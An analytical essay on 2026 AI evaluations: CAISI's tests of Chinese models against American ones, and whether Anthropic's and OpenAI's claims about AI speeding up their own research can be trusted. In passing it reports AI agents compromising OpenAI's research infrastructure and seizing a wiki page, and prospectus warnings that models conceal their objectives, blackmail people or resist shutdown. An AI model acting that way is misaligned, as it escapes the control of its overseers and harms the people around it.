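The lag looked shorter in July. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 in overall ability. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 about six months earlier, in December. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from February. Publicly known hijacking attacks never succeeded against it, but it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did and never refused to help develop software exploits.

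Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software that powers the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models gained full control on an average of 20 tasks.

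### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI borrows a method from educational testing called item response theory. It assumes that each model i has one level of ability, θᵢ, and that each task j has one level of difficulty, δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is then

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ))).

CAISI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, then plots the abilities against the models' release dates. A model's lag is roughly the time since an American model first reached the same ability.

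On the published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek solves half the time.

The method's weakness is its assumption that a model has one level of ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro was zero to three points behind GPT-5.5 on the three mathematics tests, but 33 points behind on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning; 34 behind on PortBench, which involves rewriting software in another programming language; and 39 behind on a set of hacking challenges. The last three tests account for about four-fifths of the total difference across all nine. CAISI also weights each subject equally, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test, counted as much as the three mathematics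 tests combined. An estimate based mostly on the mathematics results would show a much shorter lag.

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models that were two months old, a much shorter lag than CAISI found. CAISI responds that it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad, and that some of them are not public. Private tests are more trustworthy because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, but they are also harder for outsiders to check.

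This is a good answer to the charge that CAISI chose its tests after seeing the results. It isn't a complete answer, because an agency can also commit in advance to tests on which it expects a rival to do badly, and CAISI had already found in 2025 that Chinese models were weakest in hacking and software engineering. But those are also the abilities a security agency should care about most. The set of tests also changed between reports. The GLM-5.2 results include no test of abstract reasoning, so part of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six may come from dropping a test on which DeepSeek had done badly.

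The use of filters also affects the comparison with American models. American companies surround their models with filters that block dangerous requests. In July, CAISI tested versions of the American models with these filters off when it measured ability, and with them on when it measured safeguards. It ran the Chinese models without such filters throughout. Both decisions are sensible, because testing ability without filters measures the most a model can do, and the safeguard tests match what the public gets from an American company or from a downloaded Chinese model. But together the results show the American models at their most capable and at their safest, and no customer can get both at the same time.

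CAISI made other choices that helped the Chinese side. It ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also reproduced some of Z.ai's results to make sure it had set the model up properly. An agency trying to make Chinese models look weak could easily have skipped both steps.

The choice of American rival mattered most in the Kimi K3 test. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published scores of 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5 on what appears to be the same benchmark, ExploitBench. Kimi K3 was six to nine points behind those two models, instead of 44. The comparison is rough, since GLM-5.2 scored 21%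 in the first report and 24% in the second. The newest models are the right comparison for measuring China's distance from the frontier, but because their names were withheld, nobody outside the agencies could work out how many months the 44-point gap represented.

### Which way the agency's interests pull

The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, promotes American business. In the first DeepSeek announcement, NIST described CAISI as key to its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the office was required to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the results to promote American ones: "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." He added that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His phrase "far behind" was a fair description of DeepSeek's results in hacking but was wrong about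 its general knowledge.

CAISI's need for money creates the opposite incentive, since a rival that is far behind is a poor argument for a bigger budget. Congress gave the office up to $10 million for 2026. A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte would authorise $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called that insufficient and proposed $100 million in an amendment, which he then withdrew. The stated reason for the increase was that the office had too many responsibilities for the lower sum, and Roll Call's account of the debate does not mention China's progress. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, also asked policymakers to give the office more funding and support, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

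People who want restrictions on Chinese AI also benefit from estimates that the gap with American models is small or dangerous. In November 2026, a joint report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) described Chinese models' performance as near the frontier and attributed much of their apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Its recommendations included building an American alternative and penalizing illicit extraction. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, which would give an office like CAISI much more work.

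The think tank's Chinese translators argued in their introduction, which appears in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认"双线失守"* (2026), that the security threats it describes ultimately serve to lobby the American state to suppress China. They may be right about the think tank's aims, but their argument doesn't identify an error in its numbers. They also called China one of the world's leaders in AI, so they had little reason to object to the finding that China was catching up.

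A report that the Chinese models were weak but dangerous would suit nearly everyone in Washington, because it would help sell American models and support restrictions on Chinese ones. The September 2025 report came close to this, so it deserves a careful look, though its findings may simply have been true. Later reports fit the pattern less well. The finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheap for its ability does not help sell American models. The finding that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack is more telling, because it helps neither the people promoting American models nor those warning about Chinese ones. It is close to a statement against interest, which makes the less flattering results in the same report easier to believe.

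Nothing in the evaluations, the committee debate or the reporting on CAISI's troubles shows that a wish for money changed an estimate. Lutnick's statement clearly has a promotional motive, but there is no sign that this motive altered the evaluation scores.

CAISI's independence has since become harder to defend. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and a successor resigned after a few months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. ABC News reported that by November the office had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent head, and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, while others thought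 that being closer to the president might bring it more money. The office may have stopped publishing because of the turmoil rather than for political reasons, but outsiders can't rule out selective disclosure while it publishes nothing.

### Other estimates of the gap

Bodies with different interests have also estimated China's lag in 2026. The table puts their figures next to CAISI's.

| Source of the estimate | What it compares | China's lag |
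|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on DeepSeek's chosen tests | about 2 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's tests | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, all subjects | about 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, hacking only | about 4 months |
| UK AISI | open-weight models in general | 4–7 months |
| Center for a New American Security | Chinese AI in general | 3–12 months |

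The British figure comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which also gives UK AISI's earlier estimate of 6–10 months for the start of 2025. The British figure is the most useful comparison because Britain has no leading AI developer to promote and UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget. CAISI's July estimate falls inside the British range and its May estimate is a month above it, so patriotism lengthened CAISI's estimates only slightly, if at all. But the two institutes work together, and both need American companies' cooperation to test models with the filters off, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected institutes would be.

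Some outside analysts thought the gap had nearly closed. Analysts in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) suggested that Kimi K3 could narrow it to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. On a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 trailed only the two newest American models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations was more doubtful. In the interview *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), he contrasted Moonshot's claim to match the best American models with the joint American and British test. But that test covered only hacking, so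 Kimi K3 could have been far behind the frontier in hacking while being close to it overall.

China Daily, a state-owned newspaper with the opposite stake, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). That percentage can't be converted into months, and it depends heavily on the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro was three points behind GPT-5.5 on two of CAISI's mathematics tests and 34 behind on PortBench, so either country could use CAISI's own results to report a gap that suits it.

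Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, shows how quickly such comparisons go out of date. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index when Moonshot unveiled it in October. In December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, but also reported that it had needed only 93 days to reach the level of an American model on a different index. Both American and Chinese sellers could accurately quote that article to promote their models.

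The lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. If GPT-5.5 represents the American frontier in April 2026, eight months of American progress amounted to about 460 points on CAISI's scale. If American progress then doubled in speed, a Chinese developer that stayed exactly eight months behind would eventually be about 920 points behind, and its model's odds of solving a given task would be about 200 times lower than those of a frontier American model.

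All of these figures compare models that outsiders can test, so they provide little information about models that developers in either country haven't released. CAISI's July report is a partial exception because it included Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 was 19 points behind the best generally available American model in the report and 36 points behind Mythos Preview. Chinese developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which CAISI can't download.

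## What Anthropic and OpenAI said about self-improving AI while raising money

Officials can download a Chinese model and test it, but testing a finished model reveals little about how fast its developer is working on the next one. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much AI was helping their own research. Both also wanted to sell shares, and PitchBook (2026) noted that each had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to potential shareholders. The companies had an obvious motive to report fast progress, but it is harder to tell whether that motive changed the figures.

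### Anthropic's figures and its call for an option to pause

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted its draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales. It had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase in the AI Platform Race?* Three days after the announcement, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark.

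The publication's best-known figure is the eightfold rise in code per engineer, which Anthropic said overstates the gain in productivity. The baseline is also unclear, because the opening compares mid-2026 with "2021-2025" and a later passage compares it with 2024. Output per engineer was already rising in 2025, so the two comparisons can't both show an eightfold rise unless the first period ends at the start of that year.

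Anthropic also reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, but Anthropic mentioned that figure only in a footnote.

In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without any AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that software developers can overestimate such gains.

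Anthropic also tested research judgement, an area where it thinks people still have the advantage. It deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction and showed Claude models only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, but this doesn't show that it has better judgement overall, because the sample included only moments when the researchers did badly. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time, a result Anthropic reported in a footnote.

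Someone who only wanted to impress investors would have left that footnote out. The publication still contains some advertising, such as the claim that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one with 1,000. It includes many numbers but no acceleration factor for Anthropic's own models. The closest it comes is an industry-wide figure for the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, which had been doubling about every seven months and was now doubling about every four. That makes progress on this measure 1.75 times as fast, but it doesn't separate the effect of AI help from the effect of more computing power.

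Favaro and Clark concluded that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. Anthropic expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. It thought a pause by one company would accomplish much less, since another company would take the lead. It admitted that verification would be difficult, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

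### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on course to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). Bellan pointed out that the restructuring OpenAI completed the same day gave it new ways to raise capital.

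On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal, building an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result. The definition doesn't specify a success rate or limit how much help the system may receive. In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

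The figure that got the most attention was that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* warned that this measures how much work researchers hand to AI agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. The figure may overstate even the amount of work handed over. OpenAI counts a workday as eight hours, so 3.1 agent-workdays are about 25 hours of running time. One agent per researcher, running day and night, would produce nearly the same figure whether or not it accomplished anything useful.

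OpenAI acknowledged these problems. It said that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, and that researchers were running more experiments partly because they had more computing power. It concluded only that AI agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress" and, like Anthropic, published no acceleration factor.

The day before the announcement, OpenAI had acknowledged another incident in which its AI misbehaved, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had not disclosed a separate incident, in which a group of its agents took control of a page on a German wiki. This was selective disclosure about danger, but it is not evidence that OpenAI withheld figures showing slower research progress.

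OpenAI also said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer, after agents compromised its research infrastructure. When it tightened the rules on its Astra model again on 7 August, computing power for Astra-class training experiments fell by a further 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to work on other models. A pause is better evidence of concern than a conditional offer to pause, though OpenAI gave up less than the 59% fall suggests.

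### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Many people read all this as salesmanship. They argue, roughly, that frightening claims make a product look powerful, that the companies made these claims while courting investors, and that the remedies they proposed would put little burden on them, so the public should discount the claims. In June, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that sceptics saw such announcements as business strategy, and turned to the Georgia Tech computer scientist Mark Riedl for their side. The writers Richard Seymour, in *Jacobin*, and Paris Marx, in *Zeteo*, made the same charge in September.

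Claims about speed plausibly make a company look valuable, because if Claude helps Anthropic improve Claude, the company may pull ahead of its rivals and stay there. The effect of claims about danger is less clear. The State of AI argues that they have been commercially useful to Anthropic because they distinguish it from competitors and attract staff who care about safety. That may be true of customers and recruits, but a warning about losing control of AI gives investors a reason to pay less for shares. An adviser in the Miami Herald suggested that investors should model cases in which a developer has to pause or stop, and put a lower value on companies with weaker safety controls.

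The timing of Anthropic's warning is weaker evidence of a financial motive than it first appears. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* observes that Anthropic raised money, filed to go public and then published its warning. But Anthropic was raising money, or preparing to, for much of 2026, so almost any publication date would have fallen close to a financial event. In early May, before the filing, Clark had already put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI had published its own concerns about recursive self-improvement in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

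The warnings are much older than the share sale, as defenders of the companies often point out, but Anthropic has needed investors since its founding in 2021. Warnings from before then are better evidence of sincerity. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Chris Olah, another co-founder, were working at Google in 2016 when they helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents by pursuing badly specified goals. The paper makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's leaders invented their worries to sell stock, but it doesn't show whether they are right about the speed of research in 2026.

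The most persuasive part of the charge is that Anthropic gives up little by proposing a pause. It offered to pause only if its rivals verifiably did so too. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Stokel-Walker that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Anthropic's call for one wasn't genuine. If Giansiracusa is right that there won't be a slowdown, Anthropic will never have to keep its promise. And if a pause did happen, it might benefit whoever was ahead. *The Economist* asked in *What does "recursive self-improvement" mean for the technology?* what market leader would not want its competitors to stop trying to catch up, though it thought Anthropic's leaders seemed sincere.

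The usual answer is that warnings invite regulation, which companies normally avoid. Anthropic said it would raise recursive self-improvement with lawmakers, and OpenAI wanted the law to require companies, including itself, to track their progress towards it publicly. Critics can reply that big companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford. A duty to publish measurements might favour large companies in this way, but a limit on how fast the best models may improve would hurt the leader most. Officials can also do things that no company would ask for. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic that June to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models on national security grounds. The Council's account doesn't connect the order to the publication, but the order shows why a company might not want the government to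 think its product is dangerous.

People with less control over company strategy also gave warnings. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Many of them probably own shares, so they share their employers' interest in looking powerful. But slower development could also delay their own gains, and the letter is hard to explain as one firm's marketing because the signatories came from more than one company. The letter is weaker as evidence because the signatories work in similar places and see similar things, so if they are wrong about how fast AI is improving, they may all be wrong for the same reason.

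Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* mentions an Anthropic researcher who quit and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". The resignation is good evidence of sincerity, but the accusation is again more about danger than about the speed of AI progress.

Even if every premise of the marketing charge is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, since a company can profit from saying something true. The business professor Ethan Mollick found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's June publication, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, offers a more useful kind of scepticism in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, because his objection doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. He accepts that AI has become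 much better at coding but denies that this leads to AI that can do everything a person can, which he thinks would need new ideas.

### How much an interested speaker can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can convey when the speaker and listener want different things.

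In their standard example, the truth, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the speaker knows it. The listener wants to act as if the truth were t, but the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were t + b, where b is the speaker's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the listener's action and the action they wanted.

The speaker can't credibly give precise figures here. If the listener believed them, the speaker would add b to each one. The listener would learn to subtract b, and the speaker would then add more. But the speaker may still be able to convey a few broad levels, such as "low" and "high", if exaggerating means jumping to a level higher than even the speaker wants the listener to believe.

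Let the boundaries between levels be a₀ = 0, a₁, a₂ and so on up to a_N = 1. A listener who hears a level acts on its midpoint. When the truth lies exactly on a boundary aᵢ, the speaker must be indifferent between the levels on either side, so the speaker's favourite action, aᵢ + b, must be halfway between the two midpoints:

aᵢ + b = ½ × [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2].

Rearranging gives

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

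Each level is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. Since the widths must add up to 1, N levels fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. With a bias of 0.05, this quantity is 0.6 for three levels and 1.2 for four, so the speaker can convey at most three. If b is 0.25 or more, not even two levels fit, and the listener learns nothing.

Suppose a developer's acceleration factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 3. On this scale, a bias of 0.05 means the developer wants people to believe a figure just 0.1 above the truth. The table shows the most informative set of statements the developer could make.

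| What the developer says | True acceleration factor | What a sensible listener assumes |
|---|---|---|
| "AI helps a little" | 1.00 to 1.27 | 1.13 |
| "AI helps a fair amount" | 1.27 to 1.93 | 1.60 |
| "AI helps dramatically" | 1.93 to 3.00 | 2.47 |

*All figures are illustrations.*

Even with this small bias, the most alarming statement could mean anything from slightly less than a doubling to a tripling. It is the vaguest statement because it is the one the developer is most tempted to overuse. A developer that wanted people to overestimate the factor by more than 0.5 could not credibly tell them anything about it, even if it knew the factor exactly.

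Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a speaker may be more believable in public than in private when it has opposite biases towards two audiences. Suppose a developer has a bias of +0.3 towards investors, whom it wants to impress, and −0.2 towards regulators, whom it wants to calm. In private, it could tell investors nothing credible. If it must tell both audiences the same thing and cares equally about how each responds, its bias is the average of the two, +0.05, and it can again convey three levels. So a public claim about research speed may deserve more trust than the same claim made privately to investors.

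The model leaves out several reasons for Anthropic and OpenAI to be accurate. They will make more announcements, so they have reputations to protect, and their employees can contradict them. They also published specific counts, which would be riskier to fake than a vague description. The model applies better to phrases such as OpenAI's "meaningfully accelerating", which nobody could prove wrong.

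### What Anthropic told investors in its prospectus

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026, by which time it had a very large financial incentive to make a good impression. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed selling about 801 million of the company's own shares at $70 to $78 each, so every extra dollar on the price would bring in about $800 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported that Anthropic also had purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion to pay for, nearly all for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

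Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, had an untrue statement of an important fact when it took effect. They can also sue if it left out an important fact that the rules required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They do not have to show that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares may also have to pay, unless they can show that they investigated properly. The SEC does not vouch for the contents, as the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear, so the threat of lawsuits is much of what keeps a prospectus accurate.

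Forecasts and opinions in an initial public offering get some legal leeway, but less than in an ordinary company announcement. A 1995 law protects many forecasts by companies already on the stock market but excludes those made in initial public offerings. Judges may still excuse such a forecast if it comes with specific warnings. In a 2015 case involving the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine its basis. A company can also face liability for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2021 an appeals court allowed a suit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, to proceed partly on that ground.

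In August, Anthropic reported a research speedup just under the threshold in its safety policy. In the first amendment to the prospectus, on 2 November, it added that internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that "we may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The word "may" could have misled buyers if Anthropic had already concluded that it met the definition, as could "imminently" if its internal estimates had been far below the threshold. The sentence is therefore better evidence than the June publication that Anthropic's own estimate was close to the threshold, although it still gives no number.

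Anthropic may have made the amendment when it did because METR was about to publish related findings, rather than to attract investors. METR had been working with Anthropic's data until late October, and three days after the amendment it published its estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani reported. If Anthropic had said nothing, investors could have asked why they were learning this from someone else. A careful lawyer would therefore have wanted the new sentence included, though there is no public evidence that METR's work prompted it.

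Anthropic's warnings about danger also remained in its S-1 filing after legal review. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as saying that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic told investors that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research, since models increasingly carry out that research. It added that models had become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they are safe. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) counted nine risk items on safety, of which six concerned AI itself, including recursive self-improvement. According to a report in *The Register* that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Anthropic S-1*, the company also warned that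 its models could blackmail people or resist shutdown.

In June the Miami Herald proposed that the warning should be considered real if the language about slowing down appeared among the prospectus's risk factors. This test is too easy to pass, because investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company failed to mention, but nobody can recover a loss caused by gloomy warnings that lowered the price. Lawyers therefore include every risk they can think of, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages. A warning in such a list is good evidence that the company considers an event possible, but weak evidence that it considers the event likely. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and an investor who saw extinction listed alongside reputational damage would be unlikely to guess a figure that high.

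What Anthropic's S-1 emphasizes is more informative than the fact that it contains warnings. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz also found that recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic calls "closing the loop", was the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expected to lose to its rivals without it.

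This counts against the theory that AI companies warn of danger to attract investors. If Anthropic believed such warnings worked, we would expect it to have stressed the danger in the document it wrote for investors. Instead, it stressed the speed of its research and played down the danger. The liability rules don't explain this, because a company is more likely to be punished for exaggerated promises than for exaggerated warnings. The comparison depends partly on the judgement of Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about AI and may be quick to see any treatment of the danger as too mild. But it suggests that outsiders should be warier of the companies' claims about speed than of their claims about danger, at least when the audience is investors.

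OpenAI's claims have not yet gone through this process. Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* in October that OpenAI's share sale was now expected in 2027. If the prospectus for that sale mentions the research intern, OpenAI's lawyers will have to decide what success rate justifies the name.

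## Anthropic's August 2026 report of a speedup just under its threshold

The definition that Anthropic told investors it might soon meet comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary safety document that describes dangerous levels of AI capability and what the company plans to do about each one. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, in which it discusses whether its models have crossed any of these thresholds. The threshold in this case was AI speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

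Anthropic chose the threshold, took the measurement and had something to lose by crossing the threshold, so outsiders had reason to question the result. But any company whose acceleration factor rises from 1 to 3 passes 1.9 along the way, so an honest measurement could also fall just under the threshold.

### How Anthropic defines a doubling

Under the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, the threshold for automated research can be crossed in two ways. The first is if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at least twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. It must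 also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, caused much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

In Anthropic's example of a doubling, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, so models improve as if computing power had grown ninefold. At double the rate, two years of this progress happen in one, and the growth is 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

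In the July version, Anthropic also decided that a speedup from AI would not cross the threshold if it only offset a slowdown, because the trend in progress might then continue instead of speeding up. Suppose the easy ideas are running out, so that progress without AI would have dropped to 40% of its old rate, and AI brings it back up to 100%. AI is then making research 2.5 times as fast, but the company is improving its models no faster than before.

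This is a sensible reading of a threshold meant to catch the start of recursive self-improvement, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross. The August report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July, and Anthropic adopted this reading one week before that date. It had already revised the threshold in April. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change a threshold, or get around it some other way, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. It is unclear whether the older wording would have led to a different answer in August.

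### What a lower figure saves

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy lists safety measures for this level: ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers, logs of all critical AI development, which AI searches for problems, systematic tests of how its models behave, and an internal team that is better at defeating its safeguards than its paid outside testers. Anthropic planned to finish these by the time its models reached the threshold. Mowshowitz thought it was not that close to finishing them all, so announcing in August that it had crossed the threshold would probably have meant admitting that it was behind schedule.

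Crossing the threshold can also make outside review compulsory. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk, Anthropic must show a nearly complete version to at least one reviewer with no financial interest in the company. The reviewer then comments publicly. Below the threshold, Anthropic need not arrange a review unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests one. The Trust had not requested one for the August report.

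The most burdensome consequence would be a delay, which the policy requires in two situations. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence is strong enough, and neither situation is likely to arise in a close race.

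Staying below the threshold therefore let Anthropic avoid an awkward admission, a compulsory review and a small chance of a very costly delay. But its plan to sell shares gave it a reason to report a large speedup, because investors like fast research. A company with both motives might well want to report a speedup just under 2.

### The public and private versions

Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

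The public sentence left out how close the call was, though it was not false. If Anthropic's belief about the factor was lognormal, with a median of 1.97 and a log standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that the factor exceeded 2 was about 47%. Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high, but even with a median of 1.8, the chance is about 30%. These figures are invented, but someone who read only "not yet" would probably have guessed a much smaller chance.

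METR concluded that the July models posed low risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold, which is very close to what Anthropic had written privately. The main difference was between Anthropic's private and public wording, so if a motive had any effect, it probably affected what the company disclosed rather than what it believed.

A company whose central estimate is just below 2, and which suspects that even this is too high, has an honest reason to say "not yet". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed in November with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but it supports "about 2, give or take a lot" better than "not yet".

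Anthropic also regards a doubling as only a possible early warning. The August report, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes the real danger as progress that compounds until a single year brings the equivalent of a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in computing power. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 hardly matters by comparison. But this also means Anthropic could have admitted it was at the threshold without implying that a catastrophe was near.

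Anthropic's other choices that month don't look like concealment. METR gained access to Anthropic's data on 12 August, two days before Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covered the public report. Anthropic therefore knew that outsiders could compare the public and complete versions, although it kept the right to redact what they published. Its policy also requires it to show the complete report to at least 200 employees.

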